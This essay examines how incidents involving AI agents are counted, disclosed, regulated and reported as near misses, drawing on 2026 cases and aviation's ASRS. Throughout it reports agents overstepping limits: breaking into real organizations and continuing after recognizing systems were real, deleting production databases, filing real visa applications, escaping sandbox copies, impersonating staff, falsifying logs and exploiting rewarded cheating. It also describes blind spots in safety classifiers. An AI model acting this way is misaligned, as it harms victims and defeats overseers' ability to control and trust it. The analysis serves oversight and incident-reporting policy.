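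Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results that tools return, so that instructions planted in those results can't influence it. As a result, it can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history. This kind of monitoring will therefore tend to undercount damage that follows from vague requests.

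The share of dangerous actions that a classifier misses also depends on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside test in which auto mode missed 81 percent of them, 115 out of 142. That test used 128 scenarios that varied in vagueness and risk, and 93 of its 253 actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked. The summary is second-hand, and a language model did much of the labeling. If a classifier correctly flags 100 dangerous actions, the true number is about 120 at the 17 percent miss rate and about 530 at the 81 percent rate.

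False alarms can inflate a count of dangerous actions. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto's figure is therefore compatible with very few dangerous actions.

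Anthropic used a model to grade sessions of real use from May and June 2026 for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The model found such harm in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic's safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so the percentages don't measure how often sessions in general go wrong.

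The comparison between the two modes is also shaky, as an invented example shows:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm, all flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged sessions | 317 | 833 |
| Serious harm among flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this table, serious harm occurs in 0.2 percent of sessions in each mode, yet the last row matches Anthropic's percentages. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer, giving the safety system more chances to flag something harmless. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic could settle the first problem by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode. It chose the figures for a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, and all of them favor auto mode.

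Definitions also differ between companies and outside groups. Anthropic calls an agent overeager if it searches for other people's credentials after a failed login, but METR could list the same act as deliberate overreach.

### What each source over-counts and under-counts

| Source | Over-counts | Under-counts | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viral posts | Open disobedience, especially with a confession to quote | Slow damage, overly broad access and the user's own mistakes | Mostly reasoning |
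| Vendor disclosures | Failures at developers that publish a lot | Failures that vendors missed or withheld | Data for the over-count, reasoning for the under-count |
| Benchmarks | Whatever the authors wrote most tasks about | Failures that need long runs or real working conditions | Data for both |
| Monitoring | Harmless actions that look dangerous | Harm that the user seems to have approved, or that only a tool's result would reveal | Data for false alarms and mistaken approval, reasoning for tool results |

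The benchmark row is based on ActBench and OpenAI's account of one model, so other benchmarks may be less distorted. The over-count for vendors is based on METR's list, where most of the public cases came from Anthropic's reports. The row on viral posts is based only on the study of posts on X, which couldn't show why one story spread so widely. The under-count for vendors has the weakest support, since only the vendors know what they have left out.

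## Why vendors publish or withhold incident findings

The vendors that supply the model, the agent or a service it uses usually know more about an incident than anyone else. They can publish all, some or none of what they find. Replit promised a postmortem on the 2025 deletion and appears never to have published one, while OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that its training had rewarded cheating. Economic models of when companies reveal bad news explain part of this difference.

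### Why silence should look bad, and often doesn't

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that a seller can't gain by hiding bad news, because buyers will take silence as a bad sign. Suppose four hosting companies had zero, one, two and three serious incidents last year, and each can prove its number at no cost. If all four stay silent, customers assume each had the average, 1.5, so the company with none gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of two for the remaining three, so the company with one incident publishes, and then the company with two. Customers can then infer that the last company had three.

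The argument assumes that customers know each company has a number to reveal. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that it fails without this assumption. If some companies have no information and can't prove it, a company with bad news can stay silent and customers can't tell it apart from them.

Agent incidents often fit Dye's model. Anthropic found out only in July 2026 that its models had been breaking into real organizations since April. The two victims it was initially able to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Outsiders who hear nothing from a vendor can't tell whether it had no incident, had one without noticing, or is hiding one.

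Suppose customers think there is a 10 percent chance that a vendor has had an incident, and vendors disclose half of all incidents. Among 100 vendors, ten have had an incident and five of those disclose it. That leaves 95 silent vendors, of which five have had an incident, or about 5 percent. In general, if p is the prior chance of an incident and d the share that vendors disclose,

chance of an incident, given silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

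So silence makes customers slightly less suspicious that a vendor has had an incident, whereas disclosure would make them certain. The more incidents other vendors disclose, the less suspicious a silent vendor looks. If vendors disclosed 90 percent of incidents, the chance that a silent vendor had had one would be only about 1 percent.

A higher prior, though, gives developers with clean records a reason to speak up, as Grossman and Milgrom would predict. Suppose that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, people thought it 60 percent likely that any developer running similar hacking tests had also had a breach. If developers disclose half of their breaches, people would still think it 43 percent likely that a silent developer had had one. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches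 of Australian government websites. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Dye's reasoning also applies to causes. Suppose that, in 100 publicly known incidents, the vendor never establishes the cause in 50, finds the customer at fault in 25, and finds its own product at fault in 25. If vendors publish only the findings that clear them, readers will see only cases where the customer was at fault, although vendors found their own product at fault just as often. Readers also can't conclude that a particular silent vendor's product was at fault, because two thirds of the silent vendors never established the cause.

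### Costs and benefits of publishing

Even a vendor known to have findings may stay silent if publishing them is costly. Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that when disclosure has a cost, silence may mean only that the news wasn't good enough to justify that cost.

Liability is probably the biggest deterrent to publishing. A postmortem admission such as "our software asked for no confirmation" is useful to engineers, but a customer's lawyer can quote it in court. Companies therefore often have their lawyers commission the investigation, to try to keep the findings out of a lawsuit through legal privilege. This protection is uncertain. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on its data breach, although the bank's law firm had arranged it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers sometimes respond to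 this risk by telling investigators not to write a report, which leaves the vendor with less to publish and less to learn from.

California has created a small incentive in the other direction. Under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, an independent audit can help reduce a company's liability for AI harms, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. The law doesn't require audits.

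Security and confidentiality are better reasons for withholding details, though vendors can also use them as excuses. A full account of a break-in may help the next attacker if the weakness hasn't been fixed. The log of a deletion may contain a customer's code, passwords and private messages, which the vendor has no right to publish. Anthropic didn't name the organizations its models had broken into, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect those organizations. It promised to release one transcript with light redactions.

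A company that expects more incidents benefits from a reputation for candor, because people will be more likely to believe its next account. Candor can also help it against competitors. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways in which its own incidents were different, most of them to its advantage. For instance, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that somebody had left open.

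Dye's model depends on uncertainty about whether a company has anything to report. An affected third party can remove that uncertainty, as when a customer posts about a deletion. But victims sometimes prefer to stay silent too, as the Australian government did for a while.

### Five disclosures in 2026

The table covers five cases in which a vendor gave a public account of the cause.

| Case | Event | Vendor knew | Public knew | What prompted disclosure | Cause the vendor named |
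| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Kiro outage | December 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 | A newspaper report based on unnamed insiders | An engineer's permissions, "not AI" |
| Railway, PocketOS deletion | 24 April | About a day later | 25 April | The customer's post | A broad token, an old API command and the agent's decision |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Late September | The prime minister's announcement | At first, a vulnerability in the portal |
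| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July, with warnings from 27 June | 21 July | The victim had detected the attack | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents and rewarded cheating |
| Anthropic, three test breaches | From April | 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure | A misconfigured test; a month later, also the models' behavior |

Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened. Without knowing when each company found out, we can't tell whether it took months to detect the incident or knew about it earlier and delayed reporting it.

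Slow detection and slow publication are different problems. Anthropic took about three months to notice its first breach, but published six days after finding all three. Rules requiring faster publication would have made little difference in that case, while better monitoring could have stopped the later breaches.

OpenAI was slow both to detect and to report a breach of the Medicare portal, which provides statistics on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government documents released on 23 November. An agent researching medical spending broke into the portal on 19 June and retrieved some non-public data. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach while searching billions of runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the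 public. Nobody at the agency read the email until the next afternoon.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian hearing that the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts. He accepted that it should have shared partial information sooner, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. OpenAI could therefore have kept quiet with little risk, so sending the email counts in its favor, even though it was late. When one of its agents hacked a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI notified the state within 48 hours.

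A vendor can notify the victims of an incident without making it public. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of such incidents. In the Medicare case, the affected agency's security chief wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement", while ministerial staff worried that the company might go public first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach less than two weeks before the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

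Outsiders sometimes find the evidence themselves. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

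OpenAI published these rules on 16 September, along with six incident reports. Any employee can now flag a case, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that more complex cases have no fixed deadline. These include cases in which OpenAI may need to notify a third party, so a breach like the one at Medicare could still take months to become public.

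The first six reports show how far past practice was from the new targets. The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* imply that OpenAI had known about one incident for 38 days, another for 69 and several for 114 when it published the reports. OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often such behavior occurs.

### Causes that lie elsewhere or no longer exist

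Dye's model suggests that vendors will mostly publish causes that do them little harm, either because the cause lies with someone else or because the vendor has already removed it. The Amazon case fits this pattern well.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in an outage of a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, use to track their spending. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and that AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. The Financial Times learned of it from four unnamed people, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

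Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. This explanation moved the blame away from a product Amazon sells and onto someone who worked for the company. Amazon added that it now requires a second engineer to review access to production systems.

Both explanations can pass the but-for test. A narrower role would have stopped the agent, and a different decision by the agent would have made the broad role harmless. The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with them. Testing that claim would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same permissions cause outages, and only Amazon has those records.

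Railway blamed the PocketOS deletion on its own API command, the customer's token and the agent's decision. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "skipped past" protections Railway had already built, and that Railway has since changed the command so "this issue can't happen moving forward". Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product update of 1 May, confirms the change and says the company made it after seeing an agent delete a production database.

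But Railway already knew that the command could do this, because antjanlaban had reported losing a volume through it eleven days earlier. The change came only after the case that drew press coverage. We don't know whether the earlier loss would eventually have led to the same change.

Much of Abdelwahab's post advertises Railway's other products for agents, including the company's own agent, which Abdelwahab says holds destructive changes for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, claims that Railway's integrated agent deleted his database and its disk when he had only asked it to analyze a connection error. Nobody replied to the post, so the claim is unverified, but it is a reason not to rely on Railway's description of its own safeguards.

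In its first account, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the test environments. The models had been told that they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" ("harness" means roughly the scaffold). The same post contained evidence that the models' behavior mattered too. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system was real but did not stop the attack.

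About a month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identified two problems with the models in addition to the failure of operational security. One was motivated reasoning, such as when Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the conclusion that the real internet was a simulation, and the other was a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic then found a fourth incident in a larger search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, which strengthens the case that the environments contributed.

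Self-interest may explain why the first account put the misconfiguration ahead of the models, but so may the time needed to investigate each. An engineer can confirm an open internet connection in an afternoon, but judging why a model carried on takes much longer. Early postmortems may therefore favor technical faults even when they are written honestly. Requiring fast disclosure could strengthen this bias unless vendors must also publish updates.

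In the Medicare case, OpenAI's first email described a "security vulnerability" that its model could use to run instructions on the agency's server. The description was accurate and useful to the people who had to repair the server, but it placed the fault in the agency's software. Kwon later said that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI had added precautions to its training environments. He also advised Australian organizations to invest more in protecting their websites.

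OpenAI's report on Hugging Face doesn't fit the pattern. OpenAI treated the attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security, and traced the behavior to its own research environment in May. It also disclosed the rewarded cheating, which is harder to fix than a setting. By then it had less to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had its own records, outside researchers had read the agents' logs, 15 state attorneys general had demanded more details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to be candid, and the record doesn't show which of these motives led it to publish.

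On a generous count, vendors first attributed the incident to another party or to something already fixed in four of the five cases. If these were a random sample, the 95 percent interval for the true share would run from about 28 to 99 percent. They aren't random, since two involve the same company, three are linked to the Hugging Face attack, and all five became public. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two developers' disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern".

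The count alone cannot show that vendors' accounts are biased. Vendors usually fix what they can before they publish, so "already fixed" would also describe most honest postmortems, and a vendor that blames a customer's token may be right. Detecting bias would require comparing the vendor's account with an independent finding for the same incident. Of the five cases, only the Hugging Face attack has a published outside investigation, and OpenAI's terms excluded training from the investigation's scope.

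### What the law requires

Three sets of rules require incident reports, but only from makers of the most powerful models, so a company like Railway has no duty to report under any of them.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient | Must the report explain the cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under the code |
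| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same compute threshold with annual revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |

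The EU's Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", such as a death, serious harm to property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. The first report can be brief, but signatories should also provide regular updates and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They should include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. Of the three sets of rules, the EU's comes closest to covering the evidence an investigator needs. But the reports go to regulators, and neither the Act nor the code requires developers to publish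 them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists what counts as one. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or a loss of control counts if it leads to death or injury. So does harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for events such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

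A report under SB 53 must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state keeps the reports confidential, and from 2027 it will produce an anonymized annual summary. New York's law requires similar information. Researchers could eventually use these summaries to count serious incidents, but not to learn what caused them.

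These thresholds exclude most of the cases in the table. Nobody died or was injured in the Medicare breach, for example. The rule on deception might cover the agents that falsified their logs during the Hugging Face attack, but it exempts tests designed to bring out such behavior and applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have missed every deadline counted from 12 August: 15 August under New York's rule, 17 August under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches and 27 August under California's. It sent its email on 10 September. However, the deadlines depend on when the count starts. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from when they "discover" an incident but, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes, doesn't define the word.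 A company could argue that it discovers an incident only once it understands what happened.

A developer that never searches its logs may find no incidents. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review old runs. A competitor that skips such a review saves the money and has fewer incidents to report. A reporting requirement therefore works poorly unless developers must also search their logs, and it may discourage them from searching.

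California is considering changes on both points. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November he released recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development. These proposals don't yet bind anyone. Australia is also considering mandatory reporting, and its government may introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

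OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome such a duty because it would set "clear expectations". The company also has a commercial reason to want one, because under voluntary disclosure a candid developer looks worse than a silent competitor with the same number of incidents. A rule that binds both would remove that disadvantage. Even the broader rules would mostly cover harm that has already happened, so near misses will become known only if people report them voluntarily and have some protection when they do.

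## Near-miss reporting for AI agents

In every incident on a public list, an agent did something dangerous and a safeguard failed or didn't exist. The list leaves out the times when a safeguard worked, so nobody can use it to calculate how often safeguards work or how often agents act dangerously.

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 dangerous attempts in a year, all equally harmful if they succeed. Cause A is a vague request, which leads agents to delete the wrong files. Cause B is an exposed credential. (All the numbers are invented.)

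| | Cause A | Cause B | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous attempts | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share stopped | 99.9% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Near misses | 7,992 | 1,960 | 9,952 |
| Incidents | 8 | 40 | 48 |

B accounts for 40 of the 48 incidents, although A accounts for 80 percent of the attempts. An engineer who wants to prevent harm at this company should start with B. If B's safeguard worked as well as A's, B would cause 2 incidents instead of 40, while even a perfect safeguard against A would prevent only 8.

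Anyone thinking of removing a safeguard needs to know the number of attempts. A manager who sees only the 48 incidents may decide that A is a minor problem and remove the approval step that stops it. Up to 8,000 attempts would then succeed. The model's developer also needs this number, because some of its other customers may not have that approval step.

### How aviation collects near misses

The best-known collection of near misses is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the accident, but United shared it only within the company. But Linda Connell, who later ran ASRS, told the pilots' association AOPA that United had informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know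 what to do with the information".

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, set up its own reporting program in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union objected to sending reports to the regulator and proposed NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's system opened in April 1976, with funding from the FAA. It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, dispatcher, mechanic, drone operator or member of a cabin crew sends NASA a report.
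2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to an organization able to fix it.
3. The analysts choose some reports for closer study and may phone the reporter to clarify details.
4. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter, returns the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.
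5. The anonymous version goes into a public database.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes one of his own reports in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision on another day.

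Reporting also protects the pilot. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days of the event or of learning about it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. Air traffic controllers have a separate program, according to NASA (2017).

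By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it, so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that pilots' charts and controllers' charts showed the same holding pattern in different directions, and arranged a correction.

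These cases are good evidence that reports lead to repairs, but weaker evidence that the system has made flying safer overall. NASA chose them as successes, and aviation has adopted many other safety measures since 1976. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, and its briefing doesn't give the share of alerts that led to a repair.

NASA warns that voluntary reports aren't a random sample. It receives thousands of reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but these could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction, so the count is only a minimum. People often treat the data as statistically valid anyway, according to the reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. Reports rose from an average of about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but this 22-fold increase doesn't imply an equal increase in danger.

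### What to count for an agent

US government guidance now calls a near miss by an AI agent a "control near-miss". The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of this but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

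Two companies could apply that definition and get very different counts. Three narrower kinds of near miss are easier to count.

| Near miss | Count it if | Log fields needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked command | A check stopped a command that would have caused harm or exceeded the task | Command, target, name of the check and its reason |
| Refused permission | A person or program refused a request for dangerous access | Request, stated purpose, who refused and why |
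| Deletion undone in time | The agent was allowed to delete files but chose the wrong ones, and somebody restored them before anyone needed them | State before and after, times of deletion and recovery, who used the data |

Each record also needs the task, the model and scaffold versions, the agent's permissions and the steps that led to the attempt. An analyst needs the number of uneventful runs to calculate a rate.

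If an agent deletes files without permission, the deletion is an unauthorized effect and therefore an incident, even if somebody quickly restores the files. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and nobody was hurt, but this was still an incident because the model had gone beyond its task.

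If an agent sends the same blocked command 30 times, an analyst should count one near miss with 29 retries. Otherwise a few agents that retry often could dominate the total.

Unlike NASA, investigators of AI agents can find out what would have happened without the safeguard. They can restore a blocked run in a copy of the system, switch off the safeguard and let the command execute. If the command does no harm there, the block was probably a false alarm.

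When a danger has no safeguard, there are no blocked commands to count. Before the PocketOS deletion, a count of blocked commands would not have revealed the problem with Railway's deletion command. An earlier customer had warned about it in a forum post, and a service like NASA's could have passed that warning on to the makers of coding agents.

### Automatic counts and voluntary reports

The scaffold can record every blocked command and every uneventful run without anyone deciding whether to report it. But it can identify a near miss only if its checks detect one. If the agent in the invented deletion example had guessed the right database, no check would have stopped it, and the developer would have seen a successful repair. To report the near miss, someone would have had to read the log and notice the borrowed credential.

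People can also report causes that no log contains. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory moved them to a local copy of the site, but they got back to the live one twice. Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts, although no regulator required it. Trajectory's account mentions a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, which the agents' logs could not have shown.

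Voluntary reports can be biased because the reporters select themselves, and automatic counts can help measure that bias. Suppose the logs show 400 blocked commands due to vague requests and 100 due to exposed credentials, and users report 8 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Credentials then account for 71 percent of the reports but only 20 percent of the blocked commands. An analyst can correct for the difference because she knows that users reported 2 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second. Users may report near misses that no check detected at other rates, so applying the same correction to those would be a guess.

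Many airline programs that monitor flight data automatically also encourage crews to send a written report when an alert goes off. When an agent's command is blocked, a scaffold could similarly prompt the user to describe what they had wanted the agent to do.

### Who could receive the reports

A company that runs agents can collect its own near misses, but other companies won't learn from them unless someone outside the company receives the reports. NASA's role suggests that the recipient should have no power to punish and no commercial stake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the choice of recipient as one of seven basic design decisions.

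The most detailed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a model for confidentially collecting reports of incidents and near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report certain near misses and preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence. They would send SAFE a first report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their fixes within 90 days.

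An Nvidia executive told Axios that the scaffold is the agent's "flight recorder" because it can observe everything the agent does. The comparison holds only if the agent can't rewrite the scaffold's log, just as an aircraft can't rewrite its flight recorder. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs during the Hugging Face attack.

SAFE also differs from NASA's system in ways that could matter a great deal. It gives companies that report no formal legal protection. Accascina objects that its members would run it, rather than a neutral public body like NASA, with governments only as "non-controlling observers". He proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance behind SAFE. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed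 SAFE as a request for comments.

The federal practices of October 2026 come closer to a working scheme. They ask organizations to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with centers at NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST isn't a regulator, so it could plausibly take NASA's role. Some companies, especially foreign ones, may be reluctant to describe their weaknesses to the NSA, an intelligence agency. The White House's AI task force has also said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Companies may hesitate to volunteer near misses if they expect the centers to pass them on to officials who make such demands.

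The practices exclude actions that an attacker caused, such as through instructions hidden in an email. They are mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, so a small company whose coding agent nearly deletes its database has no obvious place to report the near miss. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that covers open models and agents already in use.

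### Should reporting be voluntary?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) recommends making near-miss reports mandatory, because existing legal thresholds exclude even some serious incidents. It also recommends specifying the data that developers must keep, requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses, and testing legal protection for candid early reports.

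In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores gives a good reason to doubt that voluntary reporting will work. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without the pilot's report, but the public mostly learns about AI incidents when companies choose to reveal them. The FAA's offer of immunity appeals to pilots partly because they may get caught even if they say nothing. A developer whose own scaffold blocks a command has little reason to fear that anyone else will find out, so immunity gives it much less reason to report. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

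I think automatic counts and reports from people need different rules. Developers could be required to submit automatic counts, which take little effort and leave them less room to choose what to reveal. Employees and users could report voluntarily, with protection against punishment, because nobody can order them to notice something.

Flores also expects lawmakers to resist giving AI companies immunity, but a rule copied from aviation would give companies less immunity than he fears. The FAA's protection excludes accidents and deliberate violations, so a similar rule would cover a blocked command but not an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

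### The dispute over Heinrich's ratio

Studying near misses helps prevent disasters only if the two share causes. In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce disasters in proportion.

Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele have pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio against his original records. Disasters can also have different causes from ordinary injuries such as slips and falls, so preventing those injuries may do little to prevent disasters. In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with fuel, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers, although the refinery had a low rate of ordinary injuries.

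Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf argued in 2004 that the critics had confused the fixed ratio with the separate idea that near misses and accidents share causes. In data from British railways, they found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency among near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths. This supports using near misses on railways, though a limited sample can hide real differences, and the finding may not apply to AI agents.

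The example with causes A and B shows why a fixed ratio is unsafe for agents. A has 1,000 attempts for each incident and B has 50. If the company halves the attempts due to A, its near misses fall by 40 percent but its incidents fall by only 8 percent. A manager whose bonus depended on the number of near misses might well choose to reduce A's attempts rather than build a better safeguard against B. Analysts should therefore count near misses separately by cause and by the harm they could have done.

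A large attack may depend on a combination of events that doesn't resemble any single blocked command. But some warnings are closer to the disaster, such as the agents' message board that OpenAI's staff found two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Too many reports, and too much in them

NASA received about 408 aviation safety reports per working day in 2023. AI agents could produce far more. If a company's agents made a million harmless tool calls a day and a classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them, the rate in Anthropic's test, the company would get 4,000 false alarms a day.

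The scaffold can count every block, while analysts study only a random sample and every case that could have caused severe harm. From a random sample of 400 blocks, they could estimate the share due to each cause to within about five percentage points. NASA takes a similar approach, sorting every report into a broad category but selecting only some for detailed analysis.

The contents of near-miss reports are a harder problem because, like postmortems, they can expose private data and weak safeguards. The reporter can describe what a credential gives access to without including the credential, and the recipient can delay publication until someone fixes the weakness. Accascina would require such exceptions to be documented and time-limited, and wouldn't let the company involved be the only judge of them.

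The company could keep the full log and send the recipient a redacted report with the log's hash, so that investigators could later detect any change to the log. NASA's practice of destroying the original report wouldn't suit agents, because an investigator might need the full log to replay the run.

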